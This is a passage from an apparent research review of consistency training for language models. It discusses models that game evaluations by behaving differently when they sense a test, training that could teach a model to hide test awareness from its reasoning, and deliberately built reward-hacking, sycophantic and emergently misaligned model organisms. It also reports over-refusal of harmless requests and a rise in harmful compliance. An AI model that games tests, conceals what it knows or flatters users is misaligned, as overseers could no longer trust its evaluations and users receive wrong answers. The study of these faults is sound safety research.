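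Jannes Elstner, who studies deceptive behaviour in AI models at Apollo Research, objected that BCT would train a model that sees a sign of a test to produce reasoning that looks as if it had seen nothing. In his words, "Learning to hide what you know from your reasoning seems bad." He noted that a sign of a test is true information about the model's situation, whereas a user's opinion is usually irrelevant to the correct answer, though he wasn't sure this distinction was clean. The summary of *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by his colleague Marius Hobbhahn, raises a similar worry that remedies may make evaluation awareness less visible without making it less common.

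Elstner wondered whether reinforcement learning could avoid the problem by rewarding only the final action, leaving the model free to mention the test. He later helped conceive RMCT, which takes this approach. The results on cues give the idea some support, but no one has yet shown that RMCT preserves mentions of a test.

A developer also has to decide which kind of prompt should be the reference. The RMCT researchers propose using prompts that resemble ordinary use, so that tests reveal how the model behaves elsewhere. Take a model that gives a dishonest reply to 20% of ordinary prompts and 2% of test-like ones. With ordinary prompts as the reference, a dishonest reply in a test earns

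−(0.02 − 0.20)(1 − 0.02) = +0.18.

Training would reward the model for being dishonest in tests. This would make the tests more useful if they would otherwise show a rate of 2% when the true rate is 20%. The researchers suggest following this training with ordinary safety training to reduce the fault that the tests reveal.

Hua's proposal makes test prompts the reference instead. A dishonest reply to an ordinary prompt would then earn −0.14 and an honest one +0.04, which would improve conduct directly if the model treated the training prompts as ordinary use. It may not, because, as Elstner's second objection held, a model might learn to assume it is always being tested during training. It would then behave the same way on both kinds of prompt, so the two rates would match and the reward would fall to zero. Its conduct could still depend heavily on whether it believed it was in a test, and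 training would not correct this. The same objection applies when ordinary prompts are the reference.

The RMCT researchers also worry that if ordinary training rewards a model for behaving differently in tests, consistency training adds an opposing pressure without removing the original one. The model could satisfy both by being consistent only where developers train or test for consistency. Its developers might then trust test results that were still misleading. The researchers therefore do not yet recommend adding consistency training to the standard training of released models. They suggest training a separate copy for consistency and comparing it with the original. If the two behave differently in a test, the original may be gaming the test, though the training could also have changed the copy in other ways.

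Another approach, described in *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*, uses no paired prompts and fine-tunes models on invented documents about helping evaluators form accurate beliefs about the models' ordinary behaviour. This closed 70% to 100% of the gap between test and ordinary behaviour in five of seven model settings, but worked no better than control documents in the other two. On GPT-4.1-mini, it reduced a 5% gap to zero, while documents promoting the opposite attitude widened the gap to 20%.

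With either approach, a developer should check the result using signs of a test that were absent from training. For example, if invented company names gave away the tests in training, the check could use prompts formatted like a benchmark. It should also include records of real use.

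## When consistency training strengthens a fault

Consistency training usually uses the model's own behaviour as the standard, so it can spread a fault as easily as remove one. If the fault is more common on the reference prompt than under other wordings, successful training raises its rate under those wordings to match. If the fault is equally common under every wording, training has no difference to remove, so the rate should not change.

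Some methods can make a fault more common than it was under any wording. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer can do this. If the model answers a question wrongly 55% of the time and correctly 45%, the majority of nine samples will be wrong 62% of the time. Training then usually reinforces the wrong answer, which makes that answer more likely in the next nine samples.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this process on multiple-choice questions in *The Race Is Decided Early!*. The model settles on a single answer to each question, often a wrong one if the question is hard. When two answers start with similar probabilities, chance in the first few votes decides which one wins. The researchers continued training on some sets of questions after one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer overtook it in any of 1,792 cases. *On the Reliability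 of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that got worse at some competition mathematics problems, and attributes this to training that repeatedly reinforced wrong majority answers.

### Seven methods and four faults

Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training strengthens faults in conduct as well as wrong answers. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular fault so that they can study it. The four faults were:

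- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests;
- emergent misalignment, or giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on one kind of bad advice, in this case risky financial advice;
- spurious correlation, here rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance";
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

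The sycophantic models learned from only about 20 examples, all of which showed the model confirming a user's correct answer. After training, they confirmed wrong answers too. For each fault, Africa and Mani trained five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters five times each and two 70-billion-parameter models once each, producing 27 organisms per fault and 108 in all.

They then applied seven consistency methods. Five turn the organism's own replies to new prompts into training targets, and the other two match its activations (ACT) or its output (BCT) across pairs of prompts. The table shows the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, for the smaller models. The last row shows a control method, which trains a model on its single most likely reply to each prompt.

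| Method | Source of the target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three replies | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | A ranking model's choice of three replies | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | A reply that agrees with one in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
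| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | A reply with the model's own mark added | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | Activations on the reference prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | Output on the reference prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Self-training control | The most likely reply | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

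ACT and BCT had the largest effects in both directions. Before consistency training, the organisms were sycophantic in about 78% of tests on average, so the rate could rise by at most about 22 points. ACT raised it by 18.8 points, close to that maximum.

The large reductions may partly reflect damage to the models. In one of Africa and Mani's tables, accuracy on MMLU's exam questions is 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other methods. Guessing would give 25%. These figures don't fit well with averages elsewhere in the same appendix, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But a model that can barely answer exam questions may also be too impaired to exploit a test, in which case its fall in reward hacking would not be an improvement in its conduct.

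### Counting the direction of each change

Averages can mislead here because results varied so much between runs. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. Africa and Mani therefore mainly report "sign consistency", the share of runs in which the fault became less common. A few very large changes can't dominate this measure, and it should be about 50% if increases and decreases are equally likely.

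Across all seven methods, the fault became less common in 72% of the runs on emergent misalignment, 63% of those on reward hacking, 50% of those on spurious correlation and 25% of those on sycophancy. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but the runs in their results tables add up to 682.

Sign consistency ignores the size of a change and counts a run with no change as a failure to reduce the fault. The self-training control lowered sycophancy in only 30% of its 20 runs, but this doesn't show a tendency to raise it. The average change was −0.7 points, and the result would also be 30% if sycophancy fell in six runs, rose in six and stayed the same in eight. The statistical tests also treat runs as independent, but the 174 sycophancy runs came from only 27 organisms. Average sycophancy rose under six of the seven methods, so the evidence that it tended to rise is still fairly good, but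 weaker than the published significance levels imply.

### Choosing the highest-scoring reply

Africa and Mani also prove a result about methods that generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that a reply with score s shows the fault. If a method draws k independent replies and keeps the best-scoring one, then

Pr(the chosen reply shows the fault) = E[η(highest of the k scores)].

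The highest of several scores tends to exceed a single score. So selection makes the fault more common among the chosen replies if η rises with the score, and less common if η falls. When η rises with the score, the fault becomes more common as k grows.

Suppose half of a model's replies get a high score and half get a low one. Of the high-scoring replies, 60% are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones, so a random reply is sycophantic 40% of the time. If the method picks the higher-scoring of two replies, it gets a high-scoring one unless both score low, which happens a quarter of the time. The chosen reply is then sycophantic 50% of the time (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20). If the rates in the two groups were instead 42% and 38%, the same selection would raise the rate only from 40% to 41%.

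The measured curves were mostly like the second case. When Africa and Mani divided replies into ten groups by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 points between groups. In one example, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56%, so selection could hardly have changed the share of faulty training replies by more than about 5 points. The proposition describes the chosen replies, not the model trained on them, so training might magnify a small difference. However, reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B fell about as much with one candidate, where no selection takes place, as with the best larger number of candidates. The proposition applies only to self-confidence and diverse decoding, because the other methods don't choose a top-scoring candidate.

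The mechanism does matter when the score favours the fault. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a similar theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and test it with reward models, which developers train to predict which replies people prefer. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from more candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Developers can make the same measurement before using a score to select training data.

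### Possible causes

Africa and Mani conclude that a shift in distribution is the main cause of the changes. The training replies differ as a group from what the model would ordinarily write, so fine-tuning on them changes the model whichever candidates the method picks. The paper defines this shift as a KL divergence but infers its role without measuring the divergence. Part of the evidence comes from replacing up to half of the training replies with replies from other models. Reward hacking fell further with replies from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but fell less with replies from a 70-billion-parameter version. The source of the replies evidently matters, though this doesn't show that a larger shift has a larger effect.

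This explanation doesn't fit all the results from the self-training control, which also trains a model on its own replies. The control reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but did not raise sycophancy, while the five methods that use the model's replies as targets raised it by 4.1 points on average. Self-training may therefore explain some of the reductions, but it doesn't explain the increase in sycophancy.

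Africa and Mani attribute the increase to scoring and selection. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the nearly flat curves, which they also found for sycophancy. Of the five methods, self-refinement and self-rewarding produced the largest increases, although neither chooses between candidate replies. Diverse decoding does choose between candidates, and it slightly lowered the average. Asking a model to review or mark its own reply might encourage agreeable text, but the experiments don't isolate this effect. Sampling could also have affected the results, because the control always used the most likely reply, whereas most of the other methods sampled replies at random.

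As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned models on randomly sampled answers that the models themselves had given to prompts without cues, mixed with general instruction data. Llama 3.1 8B became more likely to follow cues, while Gemma 2 2B became less likely to. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on harmless instruction data alone made both original models follow cues more often. Some of the increase in sycophancy that Africa and Mani observed may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

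Africa and Mani also propose that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones. The starting rate alone cannot explain the outcome, since reward hacking began at 76% and sycophancy at 78%, yet they moved in opposite directions. As evidence for their proposal, the paper reports that the replies of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this compares two models, not one model under different wordings, and answers to varied coding tasks will naturally differ more than answers to one type of arithmetic problem.

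In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards more coherently, which would make the fault more stable. This is a guess, because those runs used only two model organisms. Calling a fault stable because training strengthened it would also be circular. A better test would be to reword each prompt before training, measure how often the fault persists, and use that rate to predict how training will change the fault.

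### Why the same methods worked elsewhere

Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy with ACT and BCT in ordinary chat models, which mostly answered well when the user expressed no opinion. Africa and Mani got the opposite result and attribute it to the difference in starting models. Their organisms were already sycophantic, so the replies used as targets often contained the fault.

An experiment by Gautam and colleagues on model organisms, which are models deliberately made faulty, supports this explanation. They fine-tuned three models on harmful data with a system prompt that described the bad behaviour. The models later behaved well without that prompt but misbehaved when it returned. BCT then trained them to respond to the system prompt with the replies they gave without it. Misbehaviour with the prompt fell to nearly zero, and behaviour without it remained good. BCT can evidently help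 a model organism if it behaves well on the reference prompt.

The same reasoning may explain why ACT and BCT reduced emergent misalignment in Africa and Mani's study. Africa and Mani had created the misalignment using prompts in which the user was willing to take significant risks. The reference prompts left this out, so the replies to them were probably safer. The reasoning explains the increase in sycophancy less well. In their example, the reference prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The user offers no answer for the model to agree with, though its reply could still be wrong. The increase might instead come from damage caused by training, or from a habit of confirming users' answers, which the reference prompts never tested.

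Earlier training also seems to matter. Averaged over the five methods that use the model's replies as targets, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in organisms built from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only pretraining, but fell by 0.2 points in those built from the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. A single pair of models can't show that instruction tuning protects models in general. It would also help to know how sycophantic each version was to begin with, since a model that already agreed nearly every time couldn't become much worse.

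A wrong reference answer can still be useful if it doesn't contain the fault that training is meant to remove. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, only 45% of the BCT targets for Gemma and 53% of those for Llama were correct, yet BCT made both models follow the trained cue less often. Unlike an ordinary mistake about a history question, a reply that says "you're right" to a false claim may teach a model to agree with users.

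### The order of training and the choice of reference

Africa and Mani recommend reducing stable faults such as sycophancy before applying consistency training, for example through supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. However, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that a model was more sycophantic after preference tuning than before, as their theory predicts when the reward favours agreement. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreeing with false claims, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising. They have not tested this in training, and it would need a reliable way to detect agreement. Before applying consistency training, developers should therefore measure whether the earlier stage reduced the fault.

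Developers should check reference answers for the particular fault they want to train away. For sycophancy, they could sample several replies to several neutral wordings, then discard or rewrite any that flatter the user or assume an opinion. Gautam and colleagues corrected the tone of some of their reference replies when training against frustration. Selecting for correctness alone can make the training less effective. In one variant of BCT, Gupta and colleagues kept correct answers, corrected wrong ones when the cue pointed to the right option, and dropped the rest. This weakened the training's effect on harmful cues, perhaps because some of the corrected examples rewarded the model for following the cue.

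The developer should also compare how often the fault occurs on the reference prompt and on the other version. If it occurs more often on the reference, the developer should swap the two or delay training until a better reference is available. After training, the developer should measure both rates again, because a consistency score can improve while both rates rise.

Tests should also cover other faults and cues. When Gupta and colleagues used BCT to train Llama 3.1 8B to resist answers suggested by the user, the model became more easily misled by arguments for a wrong option. Such arguments changed 51% of its correct answers to the wrong option before training and 74% afterwards.

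## Keeping the model responsive to context that matters

A model can resist misleading arguments because it weighs arguments well or because it ignores them all, and a test that contains only misleading arguments can't distinguish these cases. Every invariance score has this limitation. A model that always gives the same answer scores 100% on pairs of prompts that should get the same answer and 0% on pairs where a change in content should change the answer. Evaluators need the second score to detect excessive invariance.

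### Scoring both kinds of change

Suppose users challenge three models 200 times each. In 100 cases the model has answered correctly, and the user disputes the answer without giving a reason. In the other 100 the model has answered wrongly, and the user supplies good evidence for the right answer. Let K be the share of correct answers the model keeps, and A the share of true corrections it accepts.

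| Model | K | A | K + A − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Compliant | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Selective | 90% | 80% | 0.70 |

An invariance test measures only K, so it would rank the stubborn model first. The last column shows that this model is no better than the compliant one at telling good challenges from bad. Suppose a model changes its answer with probability p whether the challenge is good or bad, and always switches to the right answer when it drops a wrong one. Then K = 1 − p and A = p, so K + A − 1 is zero for every p. It is positive only if the model changes its answer more often when the challenge is good.

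That sum shouldn't replace the two separate scores, because the cost of each error depends on how often users are right. If a share w of challenges are true corrections, the share of correct final answers is

wA + (1 − w)K.

When 10% of challenges are true corrections, the stubborn model ends up correct 90% of the time and the selective model 89%. When half are true corrections, the stubborn model ends up correct 50% of the time and the selective model 85%. A developer who tests mostly with mistaken users could easily choose the stubborn model.

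### Losses after consistency training

The clearest figures come from refusals. After training Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse disguised harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues tested it on 191 harmless requests that look harmful. The untrained model answered 93.8% of them, compared with 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT, averaged over two test sets. The 95% interval for ACT runs from 82% to 94%, so its drop could be due to chance, but the interval for BCT ends at 84%, well below the untrained model's rate.

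BCT reduced helpfulness most on harmless requests written in the style of an attack, where the share the model answered fell from 98% to 73%. This is probably because the training data for this experiment contained only prompts that the model should refuse, so refusing everything in that style would have worked perfectly in training. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. Some other training settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

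They warn more generally that models trained to disregard irrelevant information might end up "ignoring too much information". Their sycophancy experiments were not designed to detect this, since they measured accuracy on prompts with no user opinion and prompts with a wrong one, but not on prompts with a correct one.

Gautam and colleagues found another kind of loss when they trained Gemma 3 27B not to take on personas. A list of individually harmless biographical facts about Hitler can lead a model to answer as Hitler. The researchers trained the model to reply to such prompts as it would without the facts, then tested it on 44 figures, some of them harmless. Both BCT and MLP matching stopped it from taking on the personas. But when the facts described a harmless figure, MLP matching lowered the safety ratings a judge model gave the replies, while BCT did not. A fuller test would include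 users who openly ask for a harmless role, since the model should still respond to legitimate requests.

Training against frustration had a more serious side effect. BCT made the same model much calmer when users kept rejecting its answers, but it also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, even when it should have refused.

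### Excessive invariance in earlier research

Image recognition researchers met this problem before chat models were common. They had mostly worried about oversensitivity, because changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the opposite fault, which they called excessive invariance. They altered pictures so that people saw a different object but the classifier's output stayed the same. They traced this partly to the usual training objective, which lets a classifier rely on a few features that are enough to predict the training labels and ignore the rest.

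Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that curing one fault can worsen the other. Suppose training makes a classifier f constant within a distance ε of every picture, and let c(x) be the label a person would give. If two pictures x and x′ satisfy

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and c(x) ≠ c(x′),

then f(x) = f(x′), and the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. The researchers made such changes to handwritten digits and fooled classifiers that other researchers had trained, or even proved, to be robust. The trouble was that numerical distance is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. A developer who treats prompts as equivalent because their words or activations are similar will probably repeat the mistake.

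In 2021, Veitch and colleagues replaced distance with a causal question. Let X(z) be the text a person would have written if some attribute, such as formality, had the value z and everything unaffected by it had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so researchers can't directly check whether a predictor is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues worked out what such a predictor would look like in ordinary data, and found that the answer depends on how the data arose. In some cases its predictions should be unrelated to the attribute across all examples, and in others only among examples with the same correct label.

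This distinction matters when comparing the records of different users. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 60% of formal questions about remedies and 30% of casual ones, because the two groups ask about different remedies. A model that was always correct would answer "yes" twice as often to formal users. Training that forced the two rates to be equal would make at least 15% of the answers wrong, assuming groups of equal size. RMCT avoids this error because it compares rates across versions of the same question.

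### When users correct the model

User corrections are a good test of whether a language model has become too invariant, because the same words can express a groundless doubt or point to a real mistake. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, SycEval, that counted answers changed from wrong to right separately from those changed from right to wrong. SycEval's overall sycophancy rate was about 58%, but most of the changes included in that figure were from wrong to right.

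*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) uses 600 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects to measure both resistance to pressure and acceptance of correct suggestions. It applies pressure by expressing doubt, appealing to authority or suggesting a wrong answer, and it words each of these in three ways so that the result depends less on one phrasing. Sinha tested seven assistants and found that models willing to change their answers did not necessarily do so selectively.

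In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions from four datasets. If a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If it answered wrongly, the next message contained a reference note supporting the right answer. The table shows averages over the datasets, and its last column is K + A − 1 in percentage points.

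| Model | Gave up right answers under pressure | Corrected wrong answers given evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | +36.6 |

The two Llama models accepted the most corrections but were the least selective. A correction counts only if the model reaches the right answer, whereas any departure from a right answer counts as giving it up, so the negative figures don't mean the Llama models preferred bad reasons to good ones. Some notes may also have been unhelpful. On TruthfulQA, where the researchers built the notes from Wikipedia pages, the models corrected only 7% to 17% of their wrong answers.

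All four models' correction rates fell by 7 to 15 points when the same note appeared as the user's own claim. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a reference work is usually more reliable than a user's memory. But who supplied the note should matter much less if it contains an argument the model can check.

A model that improves its answer may only be deferring to a user who happens to be right. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) looked for signs that models were rethinking their answers. They had models track two counters through a simple program and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. The user then either asserted the opposite answer or only questioned the model's answer. Because some answers change on a second attempt anyway, the researchers also ran a control in which they deleted the user's remark and asked again.

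Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. The gap was 51 percentage points when the user asserted the opposite fairly confidently, and 65 points when the user mildly questioned the answer. The model showed numerical working in 15% of its replies in the control condition and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Most of the replies with working under those four challenges ended with the right answer. When the user asserted the opposite, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing any working.

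The type of challenge also matters. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how far an opposing opinion moved their answers to moral questions, and again by how far a polite challenge with no stated opinion moved them. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A test that uses only "Are you sure?" may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles users who assert an answer.

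The control condition also matters when both scores come from factual questions. The models that Seo and colleagues tested gave up 4.5% of their initially correct answers even when the user's opinion was correct. Agreement with the user can't explain those changes, so ordinary instability may also explain some of the 19.5% they gave up when the user was wrong.

More forceful wording doesn't necessarily help a model recognise a true correction. Awuni and colleagues took questions in African languages that models had first answered wrongly, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. The models accepted suggestions more often when they were asserted than when they were mentioned with a request to check them. This increase was about the same for right and wrong suggestions, with an estimated difference of −1.1 points (95% interval −3.5 to 1.4).

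Assistants that store information about their users need a similar pair of scores. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) counts how often an assistant follows a memory when it shouldn't, for example when the memory conflicts with evidence. Its other tasks check whether the assistant uses valid memories to personalise replies and avoids outdated ones. An assistant with no memory would do well on the first measure but fail the second.

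### Why resistance can reduce openness

The models that users sway least are sometimes also the least likely to accept corrections from any source. Shapira and colleagues had users and apparently reliable sources endorse answers that differed from a model's own. Half of the endorsed answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' answers and 27% of those from reliable sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it also seems to have rejected many correct answers. These averages combine correct and incorrect answers, so they don't show exactly how many of each it adopted.

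Differences between models could reflect how firmly each holds its first answer, so Shapira and colleagues also changed the behaviour of individual models. They told models not to be sycophantic, and in open models they adjusted the activations as well. The instructions mentioned only the user, but the models became less responsive to reliable sources as well as to the user. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the leading models and 0.90 in the open ones.

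Another experiment suggests that deferring to unsupported claims and accepting reliable corrections depend on a partly shared mechanism. The researchers identified 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed to deference to unsupported user claims, and set them to zero. They did the same for Qwen2.5 7B. The models deferred less and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The incomplete overlap suggests that training might be able to separate the two behaviours.

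### Training with contrasting examples

A natural remedy is to mix examples where the answer should stay the same with examples where it should change. Ma and colleagues tried this with DPO, using some training pairs to teach a model to keep a right answer under pressure and others to teach it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as changes in percentage points. Ideally, the model gives up fewer right answers and corrects more wrong ones.

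| Dataset | Pressure examples only: right answers given up | Pressure examples only: wrong answers corrected | Both kinds: right answers given up | Both kinds: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

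Training on pressure alone badly damaged the model's use of evidence on two datasets but not on the other two. Training on both kinds of example prevented the damage on EX-FEVER. On AQuA, it made the model more open to evidence but also more likely to give in to pressure. Across all four models and four datasets, use of evidence and resistance to pressure both improved in nine of 16 cases. Qwen3 8B, which was already the most selective model, improved on both in only one dataset.

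The mixture may have worked imperfectly because its two kinds of example differ in wording as well as in the quality of their reasons. The pressure messages use the question "Are you sure?", and the evidence messages begin "Here is a reference note". A model could learn to follow notes and ignore questions regardless of their content. Every note also supported the right answer, so a model that followed any note would have done well.

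Closer pairs would make this shortcut useless. For the vitamin question, one user might cite a large trial that found fewer colds among people taking vitamin C, and another might cite an equally large trial that found less scurvy. The messages would be nearly identical, but only the first gives a reason to reconsider whether vitamin C prevents colds. A third message could rephrase the first in a formal register, and the model should respond to both in the same way. Training on such groups would teach the model which differences matter, as long as the people who wrote the messages had judged those differences correctly.

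Developers can apply the same idea to the reward models that guide preference tuning. Crome, a method published in 2025, trains a reward model to score the better answer higher when two answers differ in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy. It also trains the model to treat answers that differ mainly in superficial respects as ties. Its developers reported better results than standard training on a common benchmark for reward models. This is encouraging, but a chat model trained with a better reward model may still reject true corrections.

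Checking a user's hint separately before accepting it can also reduce sycophancy, but it can make the model less open to valid hints. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the same 500 problems with a valid hint and with a misleading one. Under four ordinary self-correction methods, the model accepted every valid hint and followed 7.8% to 11.4% of the misleading ones. Under the paper's own method, RCA, it followed none of the misleading hints but rejected 12% of the valid ones.

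RCA scores 0.88 on K + A − 1, compared with 0.92 for the best of the other methods, but it had the highest accuracy, at 90.5% against 86.1% for the next best. When the model rejected a hint under RCA, it worked the problem out again, so the main effect was extra computation rather than lower accuracy. Rejecting a valid hint would do more harm when the user knows something the model can't work out, such as a change to their travel plans.

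### Other safeguards

Pres and colleagues give several ways to combine the consistency score φ with an ordinary training objective. One of them maximises

L(θ) + λ E[φ],

where L measures how well the model does on individual prompts and λ sets the weight given to consistency. This may not rule out a model that answers plain questions well and ignores everything else in the prompt. If L covers only plain questions, that model gets full marks on both terms. The examples behind L therefore need to include corrections, personal circumstances and documents that change the right answer.

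Training that constrains only the verdict, as RMCT can, may still make the verdict too rigid if every training pair contains a cue the model should ignore. There is still little evidence on whether matching only the verdict preserves more responsiveness than copying the whole reply.

When language or place matters, developers can specify how the reply should change instead of requiring the same reply. In the earlier example, a user asks in Portuguese about a landlord's notice. Training the model to give a translation of its reply to the English question could teach it to apply English law. A better reference prompt would be an English question that mentions Brazil. The translated reply would then cover Brazilian law, and training could also require the model to say that it assumes the user is in Brazil.

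Other examples would name the country. A tenant who says they live in Berlin should get an answer based on German law, whether they write in Portuguese or English. Together, these examples would teach the model to use language as a clue to the country only when the user hasn't named one. This design is untested, and one useful measure would be how often the trained model keeps assuming the wrong country after a user corrects it.
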